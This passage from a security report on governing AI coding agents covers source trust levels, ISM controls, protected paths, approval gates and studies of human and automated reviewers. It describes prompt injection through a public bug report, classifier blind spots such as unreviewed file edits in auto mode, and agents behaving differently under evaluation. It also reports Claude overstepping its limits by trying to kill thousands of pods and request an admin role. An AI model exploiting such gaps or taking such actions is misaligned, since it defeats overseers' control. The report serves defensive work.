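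Honest authors also make mistakes. Inside Java questions whether an application with millions of lines of in-house code is any safer than the libraries it uses. Knowing a file's origin helps a company decide how closely to examine it and whom to contact when it fails, but doesn't replace the examination.

### Approved MCP servers and plugins

Companies can apply the same controls to tools that extend the agent. Anthropic's *Managed MCP* describes a file that administrators can install to limit Claude Code to the MCP servers listed in the file, so users can't add their own. Another setting restricts which marketplaces (online plugin catalogues) users can add. Since a server's operator can change a tool after approval, OWASP recommends keeping a copy of each approved tool description and comparing it with the current one.

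Agents can also load skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. Estimates of how many are dangerous depend heavily on what researchers count. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined, counting exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or under 0.2%. Most skills in a public catalogue are therefore probably not malicious, but a company whose developers install them freely should expect to encounter a malicious one eventually.

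Approving a server doesn't mean approving everything it returns. Microsoft makes this point about publishers in its advice for VS Code. In the payments example, the company may have reviewed the MCP server that connects to its bug tracker and be right to trust it, but the server will still deliver the public issue exactly as the stranger wrote it. The issue therefore has level 0, even though the server's program could have level 2.

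### The least trusted input

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, proposed a formal model of integrity, meaning the protection of information from improper change. In one version of his model, a program may read material below its own level, but its level then drops to match. Anything it writes afterwards gets the lower level. Applied to an agent's work, the rule is:

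`level(result) = min(level(input_1), ..., level(input_n))`

The inputs are everything in the prompt, including the user's request, the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. Java's rule was similar, but it counted only the code on the current call stack. Once an untrusted function returned, Java stopped counting its source, even if the program went on to use its result. That would be a serious gap for an agent, because a stranger's text can still affect the agent's actions dozens of steps later.

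Biba's rule closes the gap, but it makes the bug fix impossible to complete. The task starts at level 2, with the developer's request and the reviewed code, and the agent reads the issue first:

| Step | Task level | Result under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | Falls from 2 to 0 | Allowed |
| Install the decimal library | 0 | Refused, because it needs level 2 |
| Edit the refund code | 0 | Allowed, but the new code has level 0 |
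| Run the tests | 0 | Allowed, without network access or credentials |
| Change the build workflow | 0 | Refused, because the task doesn't permit it at any level |
| Push the branch and open a pull request | 0 | Refused, because it needs level 1 |

One issue lowered the trust level of the whole task, and would have done so even if it were an honest and accurate bug report, because the rule considers only who wrote the text. Much of a coding agent's work begins with a bug report, web page or error message that an outsider could have influenced, so a company that applied the rule strictly would keep its agents at level 0 most of the day.

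A finer rule might track the trust level of each piece of information separately, so that only the actions the issue influenced would lose permissions. This is sometimes possible in ordinary programs, where developers can trace through the code which values affect which results. But a language model's output can depend on any part of its prompt, and the harness cannot reliably determine which parts mattered. The remaining approaches either keep the stranger's text out of the prompt or make a limited exception for it.

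The simplest option is for the developer to read the issue and describe the bug in their own words, for example "refunds ending in half a cent round the wrong way". The agent then never sees the original text, so the task stays at level 2. This takes a minute for one bug, but it isn't practical for a team that wants agents to handle hundreds of issues. A developer who pastes in the original text because it's quicker will remove the protection without noticing.

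Alternatively, a separate model with no tools could read the issue and fill in a short form with the name of the affected function, the refund amount, and the expected and actual results. Ordinary code would check the format of each field before passing the form to the main agent. The form has to be narrow, because a free-text summary may still contain the stranger's instructions. OWASP advises treating output passed from one agent to another as untrusted. Even a correctly formatted form can contain a false number, so the stranger could still persuade the agent to change rounding that was already correct. The form also discards details that don't fit its fields, and a developer may need them to solve an unusual bug.

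The company could also split the work between two sessions. The first reads the issue and writes a fix in a sandbox without network access or credentials. After a person reviews the fix, a second session that has never seen the issue installs the library and submits the code. The second session doesn't have the context the first built up, and in this example the first couldn't run its tests properly without the library, which it wasn't allowed to install.

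Finally, someone can approve a single exception, such as installing one library from the company's mirror at level 0. Like Java's `doPrivileged`, this deliberately ignores part of the history for one operation. If exceptions are frequent, people will start to grant them broadly, as Java developers did.

For most teams, the sensible compromise is probably to relax the table's rules where a mistake is easy to reverse. Pushing to a separate branch is fairly safe if the branch contains no secrets and nothing runs it automatically with valuable credentials. Installing an approved library from a mirror that accepts no uploads is also fairly safe. The company could permit both at level 0 and keep strict rules for actions such as using deployment credentials or contacting new servers. The agent could then fix the refund bug without interruption, except when it changes the build workflow.

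### External content under the ISM

ISM-2158, another control from September 2026, comes close to this compromise. It recommends that AI agents treat external content as untrusted data throughout processing, keep it clearly separate from system instructions, and validate and sanitise it like other untrusted input. Even after these checks, the content stays untrusted and must not be able to change or override system instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions or requirements for human approval.

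Most importantly, the content remains untrusted even after filtering. The Australian Signals Directorate says that measures such as filtering for injected instructions reduce the risk but can't make the content trustworthy. A clean filter result is therefore not a reason to raise the public issue's level. This agrees with Biba's rule and with the poor performance of the content filter in Goel's experiment.

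ISM-2158 is also more lenient than Biba's rule because it prevents the issue from expanding the agent's permissions but doesn't require the agent to lose any after reading it. An agent that complies with the control can still install approved packages and push its branch. It can also do damage within those permissions, for instance by following an instruction in the issue to weaken a check in the refund code. The company therefore needs to review the code to catch such changes.

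Ordinary software can enforce most of the control. Text the model reads, such as an issue, can't change managed settings, scoped credentials or a sandbox. The exception is the requirement that external content not override system instructions, because the model receives both as text in the same prompt. An organisation should therefore not rely on a system instruction for anything a permission could enforce.

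Keeping content labelled as untrusted "throughout processing" is also hard. Suppose the agent copies an example from the public issue into a test file. When the developer commits the file, the repository records the developer's or agent's name but not the stranger's. The next agent to open the file will treat the text as internal. ISM-2159 recommends logging every tool call and external request, and a company could use those logs to list in each pull request the outside material the agent had read. Reviewers would then know which changes a stranger might have influenced.

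### The level of AI-written code

The refund fix comes from inside the company, but no employee wrote it. Its trust level could depend on the model that produced it, the prompt, the inputs or a later review.

The model's name is the easiest to record. It is a rough guide to quality, since some models write better code and resist prompt injection better than others. But the same model can write a careful fix in one session and a harmful one in another if the second prompt contains convincing hostile instructions. Grading by model would give both fixes the same trust level.

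The developer's prompt shows what the developer wanted and is worth keeping with the change. It is weak evidence about the result, because it may be one sentence in a session where the agent read fifty files.

A level based on inputs is the most informative before review, because it reflects who could have influenced the code. But if the agent reads only reviewed internal files, Biba's rule gives its code level 2, the same as code on the main branch, even though the agent could have misunderstood those files and written a serious bug. Biba's model deals with contamination from less trusted sources and assumes that the program doing the work doesn't itself reduce the quality of the information, which isn't true of language models or human programmers.

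So the inputs should only lower the grade of new code. The payments company could cap all unreviewed code at level 1, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and reduce it to 0 if the agent had read a stranger's text. Only review could raise it to 2. This is consistent with the ISM's guidance on software development, which treats both people and AI as software developers. Docker's *Workspace trust* similarly advises reviewing files changed by a sandboxed agent as if they were a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

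Review is then the main safeguard. OWASP wants a named person to own each AI-generated change and be responsible for its security, and it doesn't accept an AI-generated review as a substitute. This may take more of reviewers' time as agents produce more code. Reviewers can use the trust level of the agent's inputs to decide where to look most closely, giving more attention to a change influenced by a public issue than to one based entirely on internal files.

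### Autonomy earned by track record

Teams often give an agent more freedom after it has done good work for a while, as they would with a new employee. An agent might start by asking before every edit, then edit freely within one folder, and later open pull requests unprompted. This graduated autonomy is reasonable, but it is based on the agent's reliability and doesn't account for where the material it reads comes from.

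Suppose the agent has fixed 50 bugs in the payments service without a serious error. If the tasks were independent and similar, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* tasks with no failures is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tasks without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, and an attacker will try to make it different. How an agent handled fifty honest bug reports is almost no evidence of how it will respond to a carefully written hostile one. A long record can even increase the damage. In the six agencies' guidance, one scenario involves a procurement agent whose outputs other agents had come to rely on and whose actions they implicitly trusted, which helped the attacker when a minor tool was compromised.

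There are other reasons to be cautious about a good record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a trial period may not predict what happens later. If a supplier replaces the model with a new version, the old version's record applies only loosely. A record in one kind of work also transfers poorly to another, since fixing rounding errors doesn't test an agent's judgement about database changes.

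A company can handle this by using the two measures for different purposes. The agent's track record can determine how often a person checks routine work, such as edits to the refund code, while the source trust level should continue to limit which actions the agent can take. After 50 good fixes, the developer might reasonably stop approving each edit, but the agent's access should still drop when it opens the fifty-first public issue, just as it did for the first.

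## Human approval for changes to security-critical configuration

Security-critical configuration means the files and settings that control what runs automatically, who has access, or what an agent may do. An agent can edit some of these files, and a small edit can take effect later, on another machine, with more access than the agent had.

In the payments example, one new line in the build workflow makes the build servers install the decimal library. If the library is an impostor, it may be able to use production credentials that the agent never had.

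Changes to security-critical configuration call for human approval, but approval only helps if the approver notices when something is wrong. In experiments, people often failed to notice.

### The files and settings concerned

OWASP advises reviewing many of the files below with extra care, and Anthropic lists others that Claude Code protects from routine edits.

| Files or settings | Examples | What a small change can do |
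|---|---|---|
| Agent instruction files | `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | Steer every later agent session in the project |
| The agent's own permissions | `.claude`, `.codex`, `.mcp.json` | Approve commands in advance or add an MCP server |
| Build workflows | `.github/workflows`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | Run commands on build servers that hold secrets |
| Package and build scripts | Scripts in `package.json`, `setup.py`, `Makefile` | Run code whenever somebody installs, builds or tests the project |
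| Container files | `Dockerfile`, `docker-compose.yml` | Change what a container runs and what it can reach |
| Access policies | Cloud roles, repository permissions, branch rules | Give someone more access or remove a required reviewer |
| Deployment settings | Package registries, visibility settings, feature flags | Publish private files or switch on unfinished code |
| Personal start-up files | `.bashrc`, `.gitconfig` | Run code outside the sandbox when the developer next opens a terminal or uses Git |

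A sentence in an agent instruction file telling agents to skip input checks in the refund code would affect every later session in the project. This risk is easy to underestimate because the files are plain text and look like documentation. OWASP recommends reviewing them as carefully as build workflows.

A list of file names can help identify changes that need approval, but it is too coarse to use alone. `package.json` holds a project's name and description as well as its installation scripts, so requiring approval for every change to the file also delays harmless edits. OWASP suggests flagging changes that add network access, downloads or shell commands.

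A list of files that require human approval can also be too short. The build servers run the project's tests, and the company can hardly require approval for every test the agent writes, so it should also keep valuable credentials out of the job that runs them.

### Who decides when approval is needed

In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate changed ISM-2113 to require human approval for sensitive or high-impact actions. A product that shows a warning and then proceeds without approval no longer complies, though it arguably could have under the old wording, which called for risky actions to be flagged.

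The new wording doesn't specify who decides which actions need human approval. The six agencies' guidance gives that decision to system designers or operators, and explicitly not to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need a checkpoint are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also advise holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them.

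The agencies' position makes sense because an agent that has misjudged a change will probably also misjudge whether the change needs approval. An attacker could even inject text telling the agent that someone has already approved the change. The agent can still ask for approval more often than the rules require.

ISM-2113 needs some interpretation when the action is a file edit. Writing a new build workflow on a separate branch has little impact until a build server runs it. A company could therefore reasonably get the required approval at merge or deployment, as long as nothing runs the branch with valuable credentials before then.

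The control requires human approval, so a second model's approval doesn't satisfy it. It doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the developer who started the agent. That requirement comes from separation of duties, the principle that no one person should be able to both make and approve a sensitive change. The six agencies apply a version of this principle to agents by recommending separate roles with clear boundaries and by prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

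### Protected paths when the agent edits

A company can put gates at three points: when the agent edits a file, when the change enters the main code, and when the release goes to production. For the workflow change in the payments example, they might work as follows:

| Gate | Who approves | What they see | What enforces the decision | Can the agent or its developer approve the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
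| Edit | The developer who started the agent | The proposed edit | Claude Code's ask rule | The developer can |
| Merge | An owner of the `ci` folder | The change in the pull request | The server that hosts the repository | Neither can, if the company excludes that developer |
| Deployment | A release manager | The exact release and its configuration changes | The service that holds the production credential | Neither can, if the release manager is someone else |

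Some agent tools have protected paths, which are files and folders they control edits to more strictly than the rest of the project. Claude Code's list includes Git's internal folder, editor settings, shell start-up files and most of its own `.claude` folder. An ordinary allow rule can't approve writes to these paths in advance.

According to Anthropic, the session's mode determines how the write is handled. Manual mode prompts the developer for approval, auto mode sends the write to a second model called the classifier, the mode that permits only pre-approved tools blocks it, and the mode that bypasses permissions allows it. In modes that prompt, the developer may also be able to approve all edits to the project's `.claude` folder for the rest of the session. A developer who chooses that option to fix one setting also approves later changes to the agent's own permissions.

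Codex uses its sandbox for the same purpose. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Command Safety* that the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. This prevents the agent from rewriting the project's history, adding programs that Git runs automatically, or changing its own instructions. Because the sandbox enforces the limit, the limit also applies to scripts the agent runs. VS Code's check on sensitive files is weaker because, according to Microsoft, it covers supported edits but doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools.

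Claude Code's list omits several files that OWASP considers critical, including `.github/workflows`, `package.json`, `Dockerfile` and a `CLAUDE.md` file in the project's main folder. Auto mode accepts ordinary edits in the working folder without sending them to the classifier, so by default an agent in auto mode could change the payments company's build workflow without any review when it makes the edit.

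The classifier checks changes when the agent commits or pushes them. For example, it blocks a workflow change that would send a secret to a new destination. But a line that installs a decimal library looks harmless, even if the library is a fake.

The payments team's ask rule for the `ci` folder closes part of this gap, because ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode. Telling the agent not to touch the workflow gives weaker protection. The classifier blocks actions that break such an instruction, but it doesn't review ordinary edits in the working folder, so it might not act until the agent tries to commit or push the change. The instruction also exists only in the conversation, so Claude Code may lose it when it shortens a long conversation.

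The edit gate is best at catching accidents, because the approver asked for the fix and is probably keen to see it finished.

### Required owners and branch rules at the merge

A merge gate is harder to get around because the server hosting the repository enforces it, and the agent doesn't control that server. The gate also applies to the finished change, so it covers a new workflow whether an editing tool or a script wrote it.

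GitHub and similar sites let a project list the owners of particular files. A branch rule can then block a merge until an owner of every affected file has approved it. OWASP recommends such rules for build configuration, Dockerfiles, deployment scripts and agent instruction files. The payments team's list might include these lines:

```
/ci/                  @payments/build-security
/Makefile             @payments/build-security
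/CLAUDE.md            @payments/build-security
/.github/CODEOWNERS   @payments/build-security
```

The last line protects the list itself. Without it, a pull request could remove the requirement for every later one.

The branch rule is essential because Claude Code's auto mode by default lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the project's repository, including the main one. The classifier should block the agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, or disabling build checks, but without a branch rule the agent can skip the pull request and push straight to the main branch.

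GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. If the repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the developer using Copilot, so someone else has to approve the change.

Companies that run other agents may need to set up this exclusion themselves, particularly if they follow ISM-2133 and give each agent its own identity. When an agent works under the developer's account, the developer is the pull request's author and normally can't approve it. If the agent is the author under its own account, the developer may count as an independent reviewer of work they requested and supervised. The company should record who started each session and disregard that person's approval of the resulting pull request.

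Approval at merge can also come too late, because build servers often run a branch's workflow as soon as somebody pushes it, before anyone has reviewed it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so its workflows don't run until a person approves them. GitHub tells that person to watch especially for changes to the workflow files.

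Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off this approval to get test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then be able to write to the repository or access its secrets. The payments company could get fast results more safely by running the tests on a build server that holds no valuable credentials.

Putting the workflow change in its own pull request would also help. The owner could then check the library's name and version in a single new line, instead of having to find that line among edits to the refund code. The refund fix would have to wait until the workflow change was merged, but the delay is reasonable for a change of this kind.

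### Separate authorisation at deployment

The deployment gate controls whether a release goes to production. The approver should see the release's exact version and the configuration changes since the previous release.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one way to require human approval. An automated workflow pauses and sends a one-time token to an approval application. A reviewer accepts or refuses the request there, and the application uses the token to tell the workflow whether to continue. The application holds the credentials needed to resume the workflow, so neither the agent nor the reviewer has to. AWS recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the operation, for when nobody answers in time.

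The approval should cover one exact release, which the company can identify by its cryptographic hash. If it covered "the next release", someone could add a change after the approver had finished reviewing. The six agencies warn about a similar mistake, where a system checks permission once at start-up and keeps relying on that decision. They recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.

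A person or agent with enough access can change some configuration, such as cloud roles, branch rules and feature flags, without a pull request. Claude Code's classifier blocks several such actions by default, including granting cloud permissions and deploying to production, but it relies on a model's judgement, so withholding the necessary permission from the agent is more reliable.

In the payments example, the build servers install the library before the deployment gate. An impostor library could alter the release during the build, and the release manager would be unlikely to notice. The merge is therefore the last point where someone can stop the workflow change before it runs with greater access.

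### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most permission requests are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users may reject plans more out of taste than caution, but the high rejection rate suggests that they read the plans.

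In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers at work may be more careful, since the testers had no code of their own at stake, but the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

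People did better in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overstepped the agent's role. Those who approved actions one by one accepted 40.3% of the overreaching ones. The two studies differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that more than a third of the actions in this experiment were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Harmful requests are presumably far rarer in ordinary work, so Anthropic's less encouraging result is more relevant.

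Experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than new users did, according to records from millions of sessions cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). They also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the work as a whole. This may suit routine coding, but an interruption can come too late to stop an action that takes a second and is hard to undo.

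Many users also write rules that remove most prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which let the agent run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

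Careful code review evidently doesn't carry over to permission prompts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about their own habits. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful about approvals. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported.

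Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, were less likely to approve changes to build, deployment and production configuration without careful review. This supports showing the approver the actual edit.

Larger diffs are harder to review. In the same survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. According to OWASP, reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for, so the edits they miss are often to build configuration, unrelated tests, or lockfiles (which record exact package versions).

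Reviewers may also give less attention to agents' work than to work by people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites a study in which pull requests co-written by AI were merged faster and received fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written only by people.

### A calculation for rare harmful requests

Suppose the payments company's developers receive 10,000 permission prompts a month, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The expected number of harmful requests that get through is:

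`missed = N × p × (1 − c)`

Here `N` is the number of prompts, `p` is the share that are harmful, and `c` is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops. With the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, the ten harmful requests would turn out as follows:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, overall | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| People early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
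| People after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even if the company cut the number of prompts enough that developers never got tired, developers would still miss about eight of the ten harmful requests. Sandboxing reduces prompts considerably, but it doesn't prevent these misses by itself.

An automated reviewer also blocks some harmless actions. According to Anthropic figures reported in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, an early version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of overeager ones. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless requests.

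If a person reviewed only those 48 or so blocked requests, about one in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000. People would probably do much better with that smaller set, as they did in the simulated day. This is a good argument for using an automated reviewer to choose what people look at, though nobody would see the 1.7 harmful requests it had approved.

### Better prompts, risk tiers and second approvers

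Approval prompts often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

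A better approval prompt would show the effect of the action. For the workflow edit, it could show that the build servers will install a new library and which credentials those servers hold. Ordinary code should generate this description from the change itself, because an agent that has followed injected instructions may write a reassuring explanation. Microsoft likewise advises developers to check the actual command, path or address as well as the agent's description.

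Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If a developer rejects an edit to a workflow, the agent may try to make the same change with a script, so the developer needs a way to rule out the change however the agent makes it. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

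Risk tiers reserve human approval for the actions that most need it. AWS suggests letting an agent read without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to actions such as financial transactions and data deletion. Taken literally, the middle tier is too strict for a coding agent, because someone would have to approve every code edit. Edits on a separate branch could be allowed without approval, while changes to security-critical configuration would still require it.

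AWS also insists that fixed rules, not a language model, determine an action's final tier. A model that has read the same hostile text as the agent could mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules are fairly easy to apply to configuration files because they can assign the tier from the file's path.

The organisation should set the tiers, since individual users don't seem to set them well. In the simulated-day experiment, some participants wrote their own rules in advance about which consequences to allow. In the initial randomised sample, their rules and later decisions together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action individually did.

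Requiring two approvers can still leave most harmful requests undetected. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of them and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch about 25%. The gain is probably smaller in practice because both reviewers read the same description and may each rely on the other. A stronger reason to require a second approver is to prevent one careless, dishonest or compromised person from approving a change alone. This is worth the delay for build workflows and access policies, but not for every edit.

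### Automated reviewers

Codex and Claude Code can use a second model to handle most of the approvals that would otherwise go to the developer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, the second model approves or rejects it, with a rationale.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review at OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

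The share of harmful actions that automated reviewers miss depends heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections leading to code execution or data theft | 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
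| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, early version | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, early version | 128 ambiguous permission scenarios | 81% |

The last result comes from a stress test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so its result is weak evidence of the miss rate in everyday use. The other figures come from the companies that make the reviewers.

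In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate from 89% to just under 90%. For routine commands, an automated reviewer seems clearly better than a developer clicking through prompts.

An automated classifier is a poor substitute for human approval of configuration changes, because it may never review the edit. In the stress test, many risky changes avoided the classifier because the agent made them by editing files. Auto mode still skips most edits in the working folder, and Auto-review reviews only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so neither would normally check an edit to the payments company's `ci` folder.

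Trębacz and colleagues also caution that their testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it isn't designed to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. The six agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Changes to build workflows and access policies are high-stakes if they affect production.

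### Three near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic uses auto mode for its own work and describes three actions that the classifier stopped before they did any harm:

- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors.
- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
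- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case, Claude then found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user. Anthropic's account is brief and appears in an announcement promoting auto mode, so it shows that such actions happen but not how often.

The billing request is the most similar of the three to the workflow change. The user asked for something modest, and the agent's solution would have met the request but granted far more access than anyone intended. A person who checked only whether the billing data was readable would have found no problem.

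The classifier detected the mismatch, but it shouldn't have been the only safeguard. If the session's credentials could have granted that role, the agent already had too much access, and a cloud account rule requiring a second person to approve new administrators would have been more dependable than the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

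## What a secure development lifecycle requires beyond these controls

A secure development lifecycle is meant to give anyone who approves a change a reason to believe the software is secure. The controls on a coding agent cover part of this lifecycle, but most of it requires separate work.

### NIST's framework

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the secure development lifecycle in its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SP 800-218). According to the framework, few software development methods cover security in detail, so organisations have to add security practices to whatever method they use.

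The latest final version is 1.1, from 2022. In December 2025, NIST published a draft of version 1.2, which adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but in mid-April its project page still listed version 1.1 as final. The September 2026 edition of the ISM also refers readers to version 1.1.

Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, set out 21 practices, made up of 49 tasks, in four groups:

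- **Prepare the organisation (PO):** decide on security requirements, roles, tools and criteria for checks, and secure the environments where people develop software.
- **Protect the software (PS):** prevent tampering with code, let customers verify releases, archive each release and deliver updates reliably.
- **Produce well-secured software (PW):** design for likely attacks, choose sound components, and write, review and test the code.
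- **Respond to vulnerabilities (RV):** find the flaws that remain after release, repair them and remove their causes.

Booth and colleagues expect each organisation to choose practices from the framework according to risk, cost and feasibility, rather than treat it as a checklist. The framework describes outcomes without prescribing tools. NIST's supplement on AI covers the development of AI models, not the use of agents to write ordinary software.

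### The controls against the practices

In the table below, "Meets" means a control carries out at least one of the practice's tasks as far as the agent is concerned. "Supports" means it makes a task easier or produces evidence for it, and a dash means it does not contribute directly. The ratings are this report's interpretation of the draft's wording, not NIST's, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

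| Practice | Allowlisting | Command rules | Sandbox and credentials | Source trust | Approval gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO.1 Security requirements | – | – | – | Supports | – |
| PO.2 Roles and responsibilities | – | – | – | – | Supports |
| PO.3 Supporting tools | Supports | – | – | Supports | Supports |
| PO.4 Criteria for security checks | – | – | – | – | Supports |
| PO.5 Secure development environments | Supports | Supports | Meets | Supports | Supports |
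| PO.6 Continuous improvement | – | – | – | – | – |
| PS.1 Protection of code | – | Supports | Meets | Supports | Supports |
| PS.2 Verifiable releases | – | – | – | – | – |
| PS.3 Archived releases and provenance | – | – | – | Supports | – |
| PS.4 Reliable updates | – | – | – | – | – |
| PW.1 Secure design and threat modelling | – | – | – | – | – |
| PW.2 Design review | – | – | – | – | – |
| PW.4 Reuse of vetted software | – | Supports | Supports | Meets | Supports |
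| PW.5 Secure coding | – | – | – | – | – |
| PW.6 Secure build settings | – | – | – | – | Supports |
| PW.7 Code review and analysis | – | – | – | Supports | Supports |
| PW.8 Testing of running code | – | – | Supports | – | – |
| PW.9 Secure default settings | – | – | – | – | – |
| RV.1 Finding vulnerabilities | – | – | – | Supports | – |
| RV.2 Assessing and repairing them | – | – | – | – | – |
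| RV.3 Removing root causes | – | – | – | – | – |

(NIST moved the contents of PW.3 to other practices, so the numbering skips it.)

The controls meet only three of the 21 practices. For PO.5, Booth and colleagues call for separating development environments from one another, limiting each one's internet access to what its work needs, and setting up developers' machines for least privilege. A sandbox and scoped credentials do this for the agent. The same credentials meet the main task in PS.1, giving people and tools only the code access they need. Source trust levels meet PW.4 if the company backs them with a mirror of approved packages.

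Even these ratings overstate what the controls cover, because PO.5 also includes multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring, and PW.4 includes checking whether a library's maintainers still repair it and whether its ownership has changed. A company that approved the decimal library once and never checked it again would meet only part of PW.4.

The controls help with nine more practices but don't fully cover them. A sandbox gives the agent a safe place to run tests, but someone still has to decide what to test. A merge gate provides a point at which to review code and a record that the review happened.

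The controls contribute nothing direct to the remaining nine practices, which include threat modelling, design review, secure coding and root-cause repair.

### The missing work in the payments example

Suppose the agent fixes the rounding error correctly, but a customer can still collect the same refund twice by sending two requests at nearly the same time. For each request, the code checks that the payment hasn't been refunded, but both checks finish before either refund is recorded. This bug doesn't require a stranger's text, a malicious package or excess permission.

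The lifecycle offers several chances to catch this. The first is a written requirement that total refunds never exceed the original payment. The public issue covers only rounding, so neither the agent nor the developer has much reason to think about duplicates unless this requirement already exists.

A threat model identifies who might attack the service, what they could gain and how they might do it. For a refund service, one obvious threat is a customer who repeats a request. The design could give each refund a unique identifier and make the database reject a second attempt. Under PW.2, either a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design or an automated process would check that the design handles the threat.

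The next test sends two refund requests at the same time and checks that the service accepts only one. Booth and colleagues also recommend testing how security features behave when something fails, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program unexpected input to find weaknesses.

If the flaw still reaches production, someone has to repair it and ask why it got there. The cause may be that developers check a balance and update it in separate steps throughout the service, in which case repairing only the refund function would leave the same flaw elsewhere. Under RV.3, the company would search for the pattern in payouts and gift cards, add an automatic check for it, and change its development process to keep it from returning.

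An agent can help with nearly all of this. It can draft a threat model, write the test for simultaneous requests and search the repository for similar code. But a sandbox or a command rule won't lead anyone to request this work.

### The ISM's software development guidelines

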